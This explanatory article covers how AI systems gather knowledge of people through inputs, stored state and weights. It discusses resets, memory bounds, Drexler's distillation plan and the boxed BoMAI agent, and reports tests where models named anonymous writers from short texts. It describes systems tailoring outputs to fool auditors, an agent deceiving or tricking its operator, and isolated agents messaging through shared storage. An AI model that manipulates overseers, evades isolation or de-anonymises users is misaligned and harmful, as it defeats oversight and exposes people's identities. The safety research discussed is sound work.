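# How AI systems accumulate knowledge of people: within an episode, across sessions, across users and across model versions

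## Four routes to knowledge of people, and why a designer would close them

An artificial intelligence (AI) system can pick up information about people from what they type, from earlier conversations that the operator saved, and from training, the process that sets the system's internal numbers by running it over large amounts of data. This is welcome in most products. An assistant with a note of its user's allergies, for example, suggests better recipes. But a few researchers in AI safety, the field that studies how to keep advanced AI from causing serious harm, want some very capable systems to solve problems in mathematics, physics or engineering while knowing as little as possible about humans. A *domain-restricted solver* is a system of this kind, confined to one field.

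To keep a solver ignorant of people, its designers have to stop it from learning about them after release as well as before, because people send it material all day. They can restart it for every task, limit what it remembers, or forbid training on what users send. Each of these measures blocks some of the routes information can take and leaves others open.

### The four routes

Suppose a company runs a solver that only does mathematics, and 4,000 people send it problems. An *episode* is one run of the solver, from its starting state to its final answer. A *session* is one visit by one user. In the simplest design, each session is a single episode.

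A user pastes in an exercise and asks for a proof. She writes an open interval as ]0, 1[, as French schools teach it, instead of the (0, 1) used in American textbooks. She apologises for her English and adds that the proof is due on Friday. The AI system can now reasonably guess that she is a student and that she went to school in French. It got this information *within an episode*, without any storage or further training.

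The next week she comes back with another exercise. If the system kept notes, the second episode starts with the information from the first, and knowledge of her accumulates *across sessions*. Deleting the notes may not prevent this, because the operator's logs may still hold both visits, and anyone with a good enough way to compare them can link the two.

The third route runs *across users*. The company collects *deployment data*, meaning the queries, replies, ratings and logs of all 4,000 people, and trains the solver further on it. The solver may learn from the ratings that people give higher marks to short proofs in a confident tone, or that they seldom notice an error deep inside a long calculation. Neither fact is about the French student, but the solver can use both in every later episode, including those with new users.

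The last route runs *across model versions*. A version is one released or tested set of the system's internal numbers. Suppose a company tests five versions, keeps the one users return to most often, and develops the next one from it. Even if no user's words ever enter training, the chosen version will have habits that users like, because the company selected it by how often users returned. A version can also shape its successor directly by writing some of the successor's training material. The process of comparing, selecting and revising versions is called the *outer loop*, and human engineers or software may run it.

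### Three carriers and three measures

Whatever its origin, information about people can reach a given episode through three carriers only. The first is the *weights*, the numbers set in training that determine how a model responds. The second is *stored state*: anything outside the weights that the system makes available to later episodes, such as notes or user profiles. The third is the input itself. In symbols, the answer is

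*y* = *f*(*w*, *s*, *x*, *r*),

where *w* stands for the weights, *s* for the stored state, *x* for the input and *r* for the random numbers that a model draws to vary its replies, which hold nothing about anyone. A web page that the solver opens in the middle of its work counts as input. If the solver "knows" on Friday that the student is francophone, the knowledge sits in *w*, *s* or *x*.

A *reset* starts every episode from the same saved state, so whatever one episode wrote into *s* is gone when the next begins. The engineer Eric Drexler proposed this discipline in 2015. A *memory limit* is milder and caps how much stored state may pass from one episode to the next. A *stateless* system has a cap of zero and carries nothing forward except fixed weights. A *training ban* forbids using deployment data to train later versions but does not restrict stored state.

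None of the three affects the input or removes what the weights already held on the day of release. A solver that began as a general language model holds a great deal by then, because it was trained on an enormous quantity of human writing. A reset also lasts only until the company replaces the saved copy with a new version, after which every episode starts from whatever went into making that version.

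### Knowledge of a person and knowledge of people

*Knowledge of a person* covers facts about one individual, such as the student's French schooling, while *knowledge of people* covers regularities about humans in general, such as that readers overlook errors late in a long calculation. The two behave differently, and the first is much easier to measure.

Identifying information is measured in *bits*. One bit is the information in the answer to a yes-or-no question whose two answers are equally likely, so each bit halves the number of candidates. A fact that holds for a fraction *p* of the candidates carries −log₂ *p* bits. A fact true of one person in four therefore carries 2 bits, and a birthday, shared by roughly one person in 365, carries about 8.5. Singling out one person among eight billion takes log₂ 8,000,000,000, or about 32.9 bits.

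A few ordinary facts supply nearly all of the 33 bits needed to single out one person. Living in a particular town of 80,000 people is worth 16.6 bits, since the town holds one in 100,000 of the world's people. Adding the person's birthday and sex brings the total to about 26 bits, which leaves some 110 residents. The year of birth adds roughly 6 bits and narrows these to one or two. The bits add up exactly only when the facts are independent. If someone is known to live in Lyon, for example, learning that they write in French adds very little. The solver's operator needs fewer bits because it has a list of its users, and picking out one of 4,000 takes only 12. Finding the person's name also requires that the weights, the stored state or another party's records link these facts to a name.

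Knowledge of people has no such threshold. A system can have a little or a lot, and no particular number of bits marks the point at which it can predict how a reader will react. This knowledge can also grow slowly. When a company chooses one version out of five, the choice conveys at most log₂ 5 ≈ 2.3 bits about what users like, but the company repeats the choice with every release.

Measures that limit the first kind of knowledge may leave the second untouched. Suppose the company strips the names from its logs, trains on the ratings and deletes the logs after a month. No one could identify the French student from what remains, but the solver still knows more than before about which proofs people believe, and it can use that knowledge on her next visit. Preventing identification is worthwhile in itself, but the arguments for a solver that knows little about humans are mainly about the general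 kind of knowledge.

### The case for ignorance

Ramana Kumar, then a research scientist at Google's AI laboratory DeepMind, and Scott Garrabrant, then a research fellow at the non-profit Machine Intelligence Research Institute, set out those arguments in *Thoughts on Human Models* (2019). The paper discusses artificial general intelligence (AGI), a system able to reason across most fields about as well as a human or better. Kumar and Garrabrant distinguish what humans want on reflection from the procedures humans use to judge whether they are getting it, such as giving approval after a quick look. They use *human model* to mean a representation of these procedures, which may be as simple as a component that predicts whether people will say yes or no to a described outcome.

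They worry mainly about audits. Suppose an AGI designs the mass transit system of a new city. The engineers first test it on invented city data, and its designs look sensible and come with good supporting arguments. This should reassure them if the system knows about transit and nothing about people, because it can then make its designs look good mainly by making them good. A system that also knows what people approve of could instead tailor its designs to win approval, and human auditors cannot tell the difference by looking.

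Suppose, with invented figures, that half of all candidate designs are good, and that auditors pass 90% of the good ones and 5% of the bad ones. A design that passes is then good with probability 0.45 / (0.45 + 0.025), or about 95%. If the system shapes its bad designs to please the auditors, so that 60% of them pass, that probability falls to 0.45 / (0.45 + 0.30), or 60%. Kumar and Garrabrant describe this effect using mutual information, a measure in bits of how much one quantity reveals about another. The more information the system's outputs share with the judgement used to audit them, the less independent the audit is. They compare this to a student who prepares from past test papers, whose score then measures skill at tests. Leaving human models out does not remove the bias entirely, because engineers who reject and debug the bad outputs they notice favour the ones they miss, but they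 expect that pressure to be weaker.

How strongly this applies to the mathematics solver depends on who checks its proofs. Software can verify a proof in a formal language line by line, and insight into human readers doesn't help a false proof pass that check. But a proof in ordinary prose, which a tired student reads the night before a deadline, is in the same position as the transit plan.

Manipulation is the second concern. A good psychological model of the humans involved makes it easier to hide an activity, find a loophole that a security team overlooked, or persuade an operator. The authors write, "Human modelling is very close to human manipulation in design space." A small error in building a system that models people could therefore produce one that manipulates them.

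This is part of a broader argument about bugs. Developers may have a sound theory of safe AI and still implement it wrongly, and Kumar and Garrabrant would rather that the faulty system knew nothing about human preferences. Their toy example is a plus sign that should have been a minus. A puzzle solver with its objective reversed fails at puzzles, but a system that represents what humans want, with the sign reversed, aims at what they want least. Something similar happened on a small scale when researchers at OpenAI trained GPT-2, an early language model, on human ratings. A code change flipped the sign of the reward, and the same bug flipped a second term in a way that kept the text fluent. Raters had been told to give sexually explicit text very low ratings, so the model learned to write nothing else while the researchers slept. The accident did no damage, and one case in a small model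 shows little about how often such bugs occur. But it does support the proposed mechanism, since the bug could steer the model to the worst output only because the ratings had already marked it.

The essay gives less space to two other concerns. A detailed model of a human might be able to suffer. A system that predicts goal-directed beings might also end up containing goal-directed parts, although the authors think the added likelihood of this is small.

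Evan Hubinger turned the idea into a concrete plan, *STEM AI*, in *An overview of 11 proposals for building safe advanced AI* (2020). Developers would train a model only on abstract problems in science, engineering and mathematics, and use transparency tools, which inspect a model's internal workings, to check that it is not thinking about anything else. He expects that without a model of humans, the system would be less able to trick people, but he notes that it could still create other models that think about more than the permitted subjects. STEM AI could bring very large benefits through work on protein folding or nanotechnology, but because its safety depends on not thinking about humans, it cannot help with alignment, the problem of making AI systems do what humans intend. It might then speed up the arrival of other, more dangerous systems without making them safer.

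### The price of ignorance

Kumar and Garrabrant concede that human models provide information about what would be useful. Without them, somebody has to turn each vague human need into an exact specification by hand, and such specifications usually leave out something that people care about. A solver also cannot be kept completely ignorant of people. Even a task that looks independent of people, they write, reveals a little about the human motives behind it, and an abstract puzzle contains information about its designer. A set of training problems in mathematics reflects what mathematicians find interesting and how hard a problem they think is fair. Resets and memory limits do not remove this information, because it enters through the weights and the input. A designer can still get a solver that knows less about people. Kumar and Garrabrant suggest that one trained in a computer-generated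 virtual environment would be much less likely to develop human models than one trained on human text and video.

Rohin Shah, a researcher at DeepMind, doubts that the bargain is a good one. In a February 2021 conversation with Garrabrant, which Bensinger (2021) published as *Garrabrant and Shah on human modeling in AGI*, he argues that if humans supervise a system's reasoning and correct its mistakes, the system will learn about humans from the corrections. That supervision could also make the system much safer, so a ban on human models would give up one of the better tools for finding bad reasoning before it does harm.

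The two of them came to agree on how information about people leaks into a system through feedback. Feedback on results can contain almost none, as when it only marks a proof valid or invalid. Feedback on process, on whether the steps were honest and sensible, depends on human standards that nobody can write down in a neutral form, and the system learns those standards from the corrections. Shah said that he had not appreciated this when the conversation began. He guessed, with a number he admitted to inventing, that process feedback might multiply the human information in a physics system by ten but add only about 1% in a system for sales or marketing. He thought the task matters most, because it largely determines how much a system models people, so he too would steer AI towards physics and engineering and away from marketing.

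Their disagreement comes down to what overseers can hope to detect. Since 2019, Garrabrant had come to put most weight on the difficulty of drawing a line inside the system. He thought that with perhaps twenty years of effort, researchers might learn to tell whether a model is thinking about physics or about humans. He saw no hope of telling whether a model that reasons about its overseers does so legitimately or in order to manipulate them. A blanket exclusion of human modelling at least gives overseers something they could check. Shah was considerably more optimistic about oversight, and he thought it much less likely that any workable plan for safe AI would involve so little human modelling. Neither offered evidence that would settle the point, and Garrabrant claimed only that the two approaches carry different risks and that the neglected one deserves some effort.

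Shah accepted that a system's ignorance of people would probably protect its operators if the system were somewhat more capable than humans, because it would need a model of those people to betray them successfully. He doubted that this would hold for far more capable systems. If such a system had goals, it might want more resources, which would give it a reason to study the world outside its subject, including humans, and it could learn quickly. Garrabrant agreed that nobody should rely on the approach forever. The mathematics solver would get much of its material for studying the outside world from its 4,000 users' ordinary messages.

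## Restarting from a fixed state: Drexler's 2015 proposal

In *MDL Intelligence Distillation*, Drexler (2015) proposed resetting a solver before every task as one step in a longer plan. He assumed that AI systems had become able to improve AI systems without an obvious limit, that nobody could read what those systems contained, and that commercial pressure would lead people to use them before anyone had worked out how to control a highly capable agent. Developers in that position cannot check what a system knows by looking inside it, but they can control what goes into it and how much of that it keeps.

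### Stripping, teaching and restarting

MDL stands for *minimum description length*, the length of the shortest complete description of a thing. The plan begins with a capable, opaque AI that has already absorbed a great deal of unrecorded knowledge. Its developers set it to rebuild itself under an unusual measure of success. An ordinary improvement process favours whichever product is smarter. Here the product only has to pass a test of learning ability, and among the products that pass, the smallest wins. Drexler writes the operation as

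Improve(initial-AI, initial-AI, metric(tasks, min-MDL)) → MDL-distilled-AI,

where the first argument is the system that does the rebuilding and the second is the system it rebuilds. He calls the process *intelligence distillation*. (Today the word usually means training a small model to imitate a larger one's outputs, which is a different procedure.)

The test measures performance after a course of lessons, so building in anything a lesson can supply only makes the system larger. Drexler's example is vocabulary, which an infant learns without starting from any words and which nobody could work out by pure reasoning, as with a Chinese dictionary. The same is true of most of biology and of any chemistry that depends on measured quantities, such as the mass of the electron. The knowledge that must remain falls roughly within mathematics, logic, statistics and computer science.

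Distillation would remove facts about individuals, as it would vocabulary. The French student's birthday cannot help a system pass a test of learning ability, so a distilled learner does not need it. Drexler applies the same argument to hidden plans. A plan for acting on the outside world needs specific information about that world, which takes up space. Developers would not have to find or understand such a plan to remove it, because a capable rebuilding process would create new, compact structures and leave the old ones behind.

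The developers then teach copies of this nearly empty learner from a limited and audited set of lessons, a practice Drexler calls *knowledge metering*. The lessons are general at first and specialised later. One copy might learn to prove theorems, while another learns the structural, thermal and aerodynamic problems of hypersonic aircraft. Metering works even if nobody understands how the learner stores what it knows. As a hypothetical example, if the learner's full description takes 1 megabyte and its lessons take 500, it can hold at most 501 megabytes of information about the world. Someone still has to check the lessons for information about people, since even mathematics textbooks name many mathematicians. A second distillation can then reduce the specialist to what its field requires, and even remove its ability to learn.

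A specialist's tasks bring it new information, and Drexler concedes that in some fields they reveal a lot about seemingly unrelated parts of the world. But he writes that "Information brought by a task stream need not be cumulative", because the system can start each task from the same *checkpoint*, a saved copy of its state. He adds that this is also good engineering, since a system that always starts from the same state behaves consistently and is easier to debug. A company might therefore adopt resets even if it had no interest in safety.

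The last part of the plan separates the specialists from the users. In Drexler's sketch of an engineering system, a "chat-and-sketch bot" discusses the job with the user and passes diagrams and tables of performance criteria to a second component, which turns them into a formal physical description. Other components generate designs and test them in simulation, and an explainer translates the results back for the bot to present. A man who needs a jar opener because his mother has arthritis would tell the bot about her, while the design components would receive a lid diameter and a maximum force.

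This arrangement gathers most of the information about users in one component, which does no engineering itself. Drexler says that the bot's knowledge would cover the user's language and preference settings, but he doesn't specify where those settings would be stored between visits. If the operator saves them, the bot remembers its users even though every designer behind it starts afresh. He notes that any or all of the specialists could begin each task from a fixed state. If the bot does so, it has to ask for the settings again, or the user has to keep a copy and supply it.

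### What a catalogue of designs reveals

An engineering system that starts from nothing would solve the same gearbox problem every time a customer needs a gearbox, so Drexler also describes a more relaxed policy. The system may learn cumulatively, provided it stores only finished products of its work in a standard form, such as theorems, digital circuits or mechanical configurations. In the engineering example, a *curator* receives designs from the components that test them, keeps those that are new and good enough, and indexes them in a catalogue that later tasks can search. Programs similarly save the results of long calculations to avoid repeating them.

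The catalogue would store designs in a standard form, such as one general bracket with load and length as variables instead of separate brackets for 400 and 450 newtons. Drexler recommends this because general designs take less space, apply more widely and are easier to search. He does not discuss customers, but the standard form also protects them.

Suppose a customer orders a tool handle for a right hand with three fingers and a span of 14 centimetres. The finished handle describes her hand, and if she is the only one of 4,000 customers with such a hand, its catalogue entry carries the 12 bits needed to identify her. The curator's preference for novelty increases the risk, because it favours keeping unusual designs like hers over the hundredth ordinary handle, and unusual facts carry the most identifying information. If the curator stores a general handle with the dimensions left as variables,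 the catalogue shows only that somebody once needed a handle for three fingers. The curator should also leave out the date and the order number, which would let anyone with the order book find her.

The catalogue contains knowledge of people even if no entry points to a person. With enough entries for chairs, stairs and door handles, a capable reader could work out how tall people are and how hard they can pull. The record is incomplete because a curator that drops duplicates also drops the evidence of what sells best. A catalogue of theorems would contain less knowledge of people. When the solver puts the French student's result into formal notation, her way of writing intervals is lost, and the main trace of users is which questions they thought worth asking.

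Designs also contain arbitrary choices. If a machine has 40 screws and each could have a left-hand or right-hand thread without affecting performance, the pattern of threads can carry 40 bits about anything, including the customer. A strict standard form prevents this by fixing the threads. Drexler assumes that developers can apply his measures before any system is working against them, so he has less reason to worry about deliberate messages, but the threads could still carry information by accident.

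### The bound on stored state

The catalogue is a form of stored state, and its size limits how much earlier sessions can affect a later answer. Let *H* be everything that happened in earlier sessions, *S* the stored state, *X* the current input and *Y* the answer. Suppose the weights were fixed before any of these sessions, the random numbers are fresh, and *S* fits into *M* bits. Then *S* has at most 2^*M* possible values.

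Once the input is given, the answer depends only on the stored state and the random numbers. The random numbers have no connection with earlier sessions, so those sessions can affect the answer only through *S*. A standard result, the data processing inequality, states that no calculation on *S* can produce more information about *H* than *S* already holds. Writing *I* for mutual information, this gives

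*I*(*H*; *Y* | *X* = *x*) ≤ *I*(*H*; *S* | *X* = *x*) ≤ log₂ 2^*M* = *M*.

Earlier sessions can therefore add at most *M* bits to the information that shapes the answer. If *M* is zero, the stored state has only one possible value, so earlier sessions add nothing.

The same result follows from counting, without information theory. If the weights, the input and the random numbers are fixed, a solver with *M* bits of stored state can give at most 2^*M* different answers, whatever happened before. With one bit, ten million earlier sessions can only affect which of two answers it gives.

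The limit does not grow with the number of sessions, as long as the cap applies to the total. A cap on what each session adds is much weaker. At 20 bits per session, 4,000 sessions can add up to 80,000 bits, or 10 kilobytes.

The bound is too loose to protect anyone if the catalogue is large enough to be useful. A thousand designs of 10 kilobytes each come to 80 million bits, and 33 bits are enough to single out one person in the world. Most of the 80 million bits would describe gears and brackets, but the bound doesn't guarantee this, so somebody has to inspect the contents. If the system keeps zero bits, it carries over nothing about anyone, and this is true without inspection even if nobody understands how the system works. Drexler had such systems in mind, and this is the best argument for a full reset over a small memory.

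Even a few bits can matter, because the bound limits how much information passes between sessions, not how useful it is. One stored bit could record that this operator approved a false proof last time. A few more could identify a mathematician whose published biography is already in the weights. The next session could then draw on the whole biography, although the earlier one passed on only the mathematician's identity.

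### Where the bound stops

The biography was in the weights before the first session, so the bound does not apply to it. A solver with no stored state may even recognise a message's writer from her style if the weights hold other things she wrote.

The input is a second gap. The French student may paste in last week's proof and ask about its sixth line. The solver wrote that proof in reply to her first message, so traces of the first session come back with the second. Without the condition that the input is given, the bound becomes

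*I*(*H*; *Y*) ≤ *I*(*H*; *X*) + *M*,

and the first term on the right can be as large as whatever the user pastes in. Engineers do this constantly, since last month's bracket reappears in this month's assembly drawing. A solver that searches the web can also come across its own earlier answers if a user has posted them.

The derivation also assumes that *S* includes every place where one episode can write and another can read. If engineers restore the solver's own files but forget a shared disk or a temporary folder, *M* is as large as the forgotten place allows. METR (August 2026), an organisation that tests advanced AI systems, found that supposedly isolated OpenAI agents had exchanged messages through a shared place, so a reset depends on the episodes being truly isolated.

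### A short goal with a long memory

A system's goals can also be short-term. In *Asymptotically Unambitious Artificial General Intelligence*, Cohen, Vellambi and Hutter (2019) designed BoMAI (Boxed Myopic Artificial Intelligence), an agent whose goal ends with each episode, although its memory does not. BoMAI is a *reinforcement learner*, a system that learns to choose actions that bring it a numerical reward. They worry that a very capable reinforcement learner might take power over people to control its own reward.

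BoMAI runs on a computer in a sealed room with a human operator. At each step it prints some text on a screen, and the operator types a reply and a reward between 0 and 1. Opening the door ends the episode, and any remaining steps earn zero. BoMAI chooses its actions to maximise the expected value of

*r*ⱼ + *r*ⱼ₊₁ + … + *r*ₘ₋₁,

the rewards from the present step *j* to the last step of the episode, *m* − 1. Whatever it might cause in the outside world through the operator would happen after the last of these rewards, so it has nothing to gain from power out there.

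BoMAI's beliefs carry over from one episode to the next. It maintains a large set of candidate *world-models*, each a program that predicts what the operator will type and what reward will follow. After every step it raises the probability of the models that predicted well and lowers that of the others, so the probabilities reflect the history of all episodes. At the start of an episode it adopts the most probable model so far. Cohen and colleagues prove that if the true model is among the candidates, BoMAI's predictions for an episode approach the truth as the number of episodes grows. If one step can turn out in *N* different ways, the history after *i* episodes can hold up to *i* × *m* × log₂ *N* bits, so *M* in the bound above grows without limit.

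Much of what BoMAI learns concerns people. The operator gives the rewards, so a model that predicts them well is a model of what the operator approves of, which is a human model in Kumar and Garrabrant's sense. A second person, the mentor, sometimes chooses the actions for a whole episode. BoMAI keeps separate hypotheses about how the mentor decides, and it calls on the mentor with probability min(1, *η* × *IG*), where *IG* is the information it expects to gain from the episode and *η* is a constant. This probability falls towards zero over time, and Cohen and colleagues prove that BoMAI's expected reward is eventually at least as high as the mentor's.

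If the engineers reset BoMAI's history before each episode, it would always begin with its original beliefs, call on the mentor as often as in its first episode and never improve from one episode to the next. The proofs would no longer apply, because they concern what happens after many remembered episodes.

BoMAI's design does restrict memory, but during the episode. Each candidate model may use only a limited number of memory cells, *ℓ*, to make predictions while the door is closed, and any number between episodes. Its starting probability is proportional to *β*^*ℓ*, with *β* between 0 and 1. If *β* is one half, each extra cell halves the probability. This penalty favours models that treat the outside world as frozen until the door opens. Without it, BoMAI might come to believe that it could raise its reward by tricking the operator into having someone alter the computer's memory later.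 The approach relies on the assumption that models which track such outside events need more space than the true model, and there is only preliminary evidence for this in the paper.

BoMAI's goal ends with the episode, but it can still deceive the operator within it. Cohen and colleagues say that the agent has an incentive to give convincing answers, and that these will be correct only as far as the operator can recognise correctness. They don't consider this dangerous, because the deception stays in the room and people can respond by trial and error. A team that finds a fault in one answer can ask BoMAI for the best case against the next, and so become a better judge. This is a reasonable reply to the worry about power, but it is less reassuring for anyone who wants a system that knows little about people, because BoMAI can also learn from every earlier reaction and may improve faster than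 the team does.

*Intelligence and Unambitiousness Using Algorithmic Information Theory* (Cohen, Vellambi and Hutter, 2021) describes a variant of BoMAI meant to reduce deception. The operator gives BoMAI no reward. At the end of an episode, BoMAI shows him a description of a possible event, and he enters the probability he gives it. The score is the natural logarithm of that probability if the event later happens, or of one minus the probability if it does not. Giving 90% to an event that happens scores about −0.11, against −0.69 for 50%. BoMAI aims for a high score, so it does best by telling the operator things that improve his predictions. It also receives a log of how past events turned out, which grows with each episode. This setup gives it a better reason to be honest, but to do well it has to learn how a person's beliefs change in response to text, which is detailed knowledge of people.

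Nobody can build BoMAI as described, because it would have to simulate the entire world alongside many alternatives. Its safety guarantee also holds only with high probability and only after enough episodes, and the case for safety before then rests on informal arguments. The design still helps separate two properties that the word "episodic" tends to blur: how long a system's goal lasts and how long its memory lasts. BoMAI has a short-lived goal and a long memory, but a system can also have a long-lived goal and no memory. If a company trains a solver on whether users come back the following week, then fixes the weights and resets it before every task, the solver may still act in ways that bring people back, because training rewarded it for effects beyond the episode and the reset does not undo that.

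### Combination and inference

Drexler does not claim that his measures make a system safe. Narrow specialists are of limited use alone, so developers will combine them, and he warns that a combination of safe parts could have broad and effectively unconstrained abilities. He also sees no sharp boundary between the reasoning used in circuit design and in strategic planning, since both involve working out the means to an end. The Future of Humanity Institute, the Oxford research centre that published his report, likewise described the range of safe applications as an open question.

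The same caution applies to stored state. If ten components may each keep 1,000 bits and can read one another's notes, the whole system can keep 10,000 bits. Resetting nine of them achieves little if the tenth records everything that passes between them. An operator who wants the guarantee of a zero-bit memory has to apply that limit to the whole system, including the component that talks to users.

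Drexler (2019), in *Reframing Superintelligence*, again lists checkpoints and restarts among the ways to constrain AI systems, now within a broader proposal to replace a single general agent with many specialised services. He says such measures mitigate the problem of controlling a general agent but do not solve it, because anyone with services this capable could presumably use them to build a general agent. He also argues that a system, such as a machine translator, can keep to a bounded task while knowing a great deal about the world. This weakens the case for keeping AI systems ignorant as a general rule, although translation requires knowledge of people in a way that theorem proving does not.

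His other caveat is that metering controls only the information that enters, and a capable learner can infer more than its lessons contain. The limits are sometimes clear, since nobody will derive Chinese vocabulary from algebra. But Drexler writes that for samples of informal knowledge about the world, the extent of possible inference may be "extraordinarily hard to judge". Users' messages are informal in this way, as the French student's brackets show.

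## Naming a writer from a single message

A few lines of ordinary prose can be enough for an AI model to name the person who wrote them. The journalist Kelsey Piper tests new models from the large AI companies by pasting in a passage she has never published and asking who wrote it. In April 2026 she gave Claude Opus 4.7, which Anthropic had just released, the 125-word opening of a draft column about *Servant of the People*, a Ukrainian television comedy. The model replied that she was the most likely author.

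In The Argument's *I can never talk to an AI anonymously again*, Piper described running the tests with memory off, no information about herself in the account and the private "incognito" mode on. A friend got the same answer on his computer, and she got it again through the API, which lets programs send text straight to a model. These checks were necessary because the software around a model can pass it facts about the account holder. *Frontier models need only one text to unmask its human or AI author* (Desai, Bölöni-Turgut and colleagues, 2026) describes a much larger test. In an early run, a coding tool quoted the account holder's email address while attributing a text that person had written.

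Piper tried four more of her own texts and put the same passages to rival models from OpenAI and Google.

| Unpublished text | Claude Opus 4.7 | ChatGPT | Gemini |
|---|---|---|---|
| Draft column | Piper | Matthew Yglesias | Scott Alexander |
| School progress report | Piper | Freddie deBoer | Duncan Sabien |
| Film review | Piper | Piper | Ursula Vernon |
| Fantasy novel | Piper | K.J. Parker | not reported |
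| College application essay | Piper | Piper | not reported |

Piper had never published a film review, and a week earlier the previous version, Opus 4.6, had firmly attributed this one to somebody else. It took about 500 words of the novel, instead of 125, for Claude to identify her. The application essay was 15 years old, and Piper had to press Claude before it would identify a student. The essay also describes a policy debate, which she thinks may have helped. Megan McArdle, a *Washington Post* columnist, had similar results with her own unpublished work. She reports, in an excerpt in FlowingData's *Writing style as your digital fingerprint* (2026), that it took 1,132 words of a science fiction novel for Claude to name her, and fewer words of the eulogy she gave for her mother.

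The method failed on Piper's friends who had hardly any writing online under their own names, but some of the wrong answers were close. When she pasted in remarks that one friend had made in a group chat, Claude guessed two other members of the group, both close friends of the writer, and one of them was Piper. It also attributed a second friend's writing to a third. Piper suspects that people pick up habits of style from those around them. If so, the writing of someone who has published nothing may still reveal who their friends are.

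### A proof of Pythagoras' theorem

An AI used to solve mathematics problems would receive few columns or eulogies. In *A case study on truesight capabilities of Claude Opus 4.7*, Olli Järviniemi tested the model on texts closer to what such an AI would usually receive. "Truesight" is slang for recognising people from their writing alone. Järviniemi is a Finnish researcher who has a doctorate in number theory, has taken part in mathematics competitions and has written about deception by language models. He gave Opus 4.7 no memory files and no instructions except his question. He had written the texts the month before, after the model's training data ended, and none of them had been online.

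Järviniemi's shortest input was two remarks he had made to friends, translated from Finnish. In one he wondered how much a task depended on step-by-step reasoning and how much on "black truesight-magia". In the other he said that Claude found it trivial to pick out the author of a text from a list of about 20 Finns. In 30 runs the model answered "Olli Järviniemi" 12 times and "Oliver Järviniemi" once. In the other 17 it named Kaj Sotala, another Finn who writes on LessWrong, a forum for discussing AI and reasoning. When Järviniemi gave only the first remark, in the original Finnish, the model named Sotala in 23 of 30 runs and Järviniemi, with either first name, in 4.

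He also submitted a 300-word proof of Pythagoras' theorem in Finnish. The proof takes the unusual approach of writing *a* ¤ *b* for the hypotenuse of a right-angled triangle with legs *a* and *b*, then working out what the operation ¤ must be.

1. The order of the legs makes no difference, so *a* ¤ *b* = *b* ¤ *a*. In a box with sides *a*, *b* and *c*, both (*a* ¤ *b*) ¤ *c* and *a* ¤ (*b* ¤ *c*) give the diagonal through the box, so the grouping makes no difference either.
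2. Let *f*(*n*) be 1 ¤ 1 ¤ … ¤ 1 with *n* ones. Then *f*(*n* + *m*) = *f*(*n*) ¤ *f*(*m*).
3. Enlarging a triangle *k* times enlarges its hypotenuse *k* times, so combining *n* copies of *k* gives *k* × *f*(*n*). If *k* is itself *f*(*m*), this combines *nm* ones, and therefore *f*(*nm*) = *f*(*n*) × *f*(*m*).
4. The function *f* also grows with *n*, and the only growing functions with the property in step 3 have the form *f*(*n*) = *n*^*c*. A look at squared paper shows that *f*(2) = √2. So *c* is one half and *f*(*n*) = √*n*.
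5. Step 2 now reads √*n* ¤ √*m* = √(*n* + *m*), which means that *n* ¤ *m* = √(*n*² + *m*²) for whole numbers.

The text ends with a remark that continuity and scaling, "etc. etc.", cover the other lengths. Opus 4.7 named Järviniemi in five of six runs and made no specific guess in the other. He was still its top guess when the proof was in English.

The proof doesn't mention its author, his work or his country, but solving for an unknown operation in this way is a standard exercise in mathematics competitions. Opus 4.7 recognised the competition style, and Järviniemi is among the first people it lists when asked about Finnish competitors. He thinks his writing style also helped. For example, he opens the proof by asking his friends whether they have ever seen one like it.

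Software that translated this proof into formal notation would remove the Finnish and the chatty opening but keep the choice of method. Järviniemi didn't test a formal version, so his trials don't show whether the method alone would identify him. A user who submits only the statement of the theorem reveals much less, since people have been asking for proofs of it for more than two thousand years.

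### From clues to a name

A message like this supplies clues, and the weights supply people whom the clues might fit. The model's task resembles a calculation with Bayes' rule:

*P*(person | text) ∝ *P*(person) × *P*(text | person).

The last term measures how likely this person would be to write such a text. The term before it, the *prior*, measures how likely it was, before the model read anything, that this person was the author. This sum describes language models' answers well, although they don't carry it out explicitly.

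Singling out one person among eight billion takes 32.9 bits of information, and each clue in the proof supplies some of them. Finland has about 5.6 million inhabitants, or one in 1,430 of the world's people, so learning that the writer is Finnish supplies log₂ 1,430 ≈ 10.5 bits and leaves about 22.4. The figures from here on are invented. Suppose 2,000 Finns have trained seriously for mathematics competitions. Recognising the writer as one of them supplies another 11.5 bits and leaves 11.

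The style of 300 words might not supply 11 bits, but the model may be able to identify the writer with fewer. If only 15 of the 2,000 competitors have left enough text online for the weights to describe them, the model can name only those 15, and picking one of them takes 3.9 bits. The other 7 bits come from a prior that gives almost no weight to the remaining 1,985 competitors. The prior helps when the writer is Järviniemi, but if one of the 1,985 sent the same kind of proof, the model might well call that person Järviniemi too. Piper's friends were mistaken for one another in much the same way.

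For the two short remarks, the model had narrowed the writer down to Järviniemi or Sotala, and it named the right man in 12 of 30 runs. If that share roughly measures the model's confidence, it was −log₂ 0.4 ≈ 1.3 bits short of certainty, so the remarks and the weights together had supplied about 31.6 of the 32.9 bits.

Changing a single clue can lead the model to name a different person. An Estonian researcher repeated the experiment in a comment on Järviniemi's post, using one message that showed his nationality and another that showed his interest in AI safety. In two versions, the most common answer was Kaarel Hänni, an Estonian. In the version that mentioned MATS, a training programme for AI safety researchers, 7 of 10 answers were Rauno Arike. When the commenter replaced Estonia with Finland in that version, the model gave the commenter's name five times and Järviniemi's five times.

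The model's success with the English proof is harder to explain, because the language no longer supplied its 10.5 bits. Either the method and style held more evidence than the model needed, or the translation kept some trace of Finnish habits.

### Doubts about the trials

The trials were informal. Järviniemi ran his in a couple of days and calls them quick and exploratory. Six runs on one text are also weak evidence about other texts, because only the random numbers *r* change between runs. Opus 4.7 consistently named him from a 500-word discussion of the philosophy of science, so he shortened it from the end to see how much text the model needed. The model still named him in 6 of 12 runs on one shortened version, but in none after he cut one more sentence, an awkward one about his anxiety over what other people would dismiss.

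Some of the prompts also steered the model. In *Claude knows who you are*, Patrick Stevens calls himself one of the most minor people ever to have written on the internet. Yet Opus 4.7 named him from two paragraphs about a jiu-jitsu move, a subject on which he had published perhaps three short comments. In his question, he told the model that it had identified him several times before, which made a confident answer more likely and implied that his writing was easy to find. When he asked the question without the two paragraphs, the model did not name him, so the paragraphs contributed something, although his trial can't show how much.

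The model's prior about who wrote a text is a more serious problem. Järviniemi asked Opus 4.7 to name the author of a single sentence, which said only that a topic had come up in a discussion with the writer's mother. When the model agreed to guess, its most common answer was Scott Alexander, a well-known blogger. If Alexander had written the sentence, the test would have looked like a success. Tests that well-known writers run on themselves will therefore overstate the method's accuracy, and only tests that include unknown writers can show how often the model names the wrong person.

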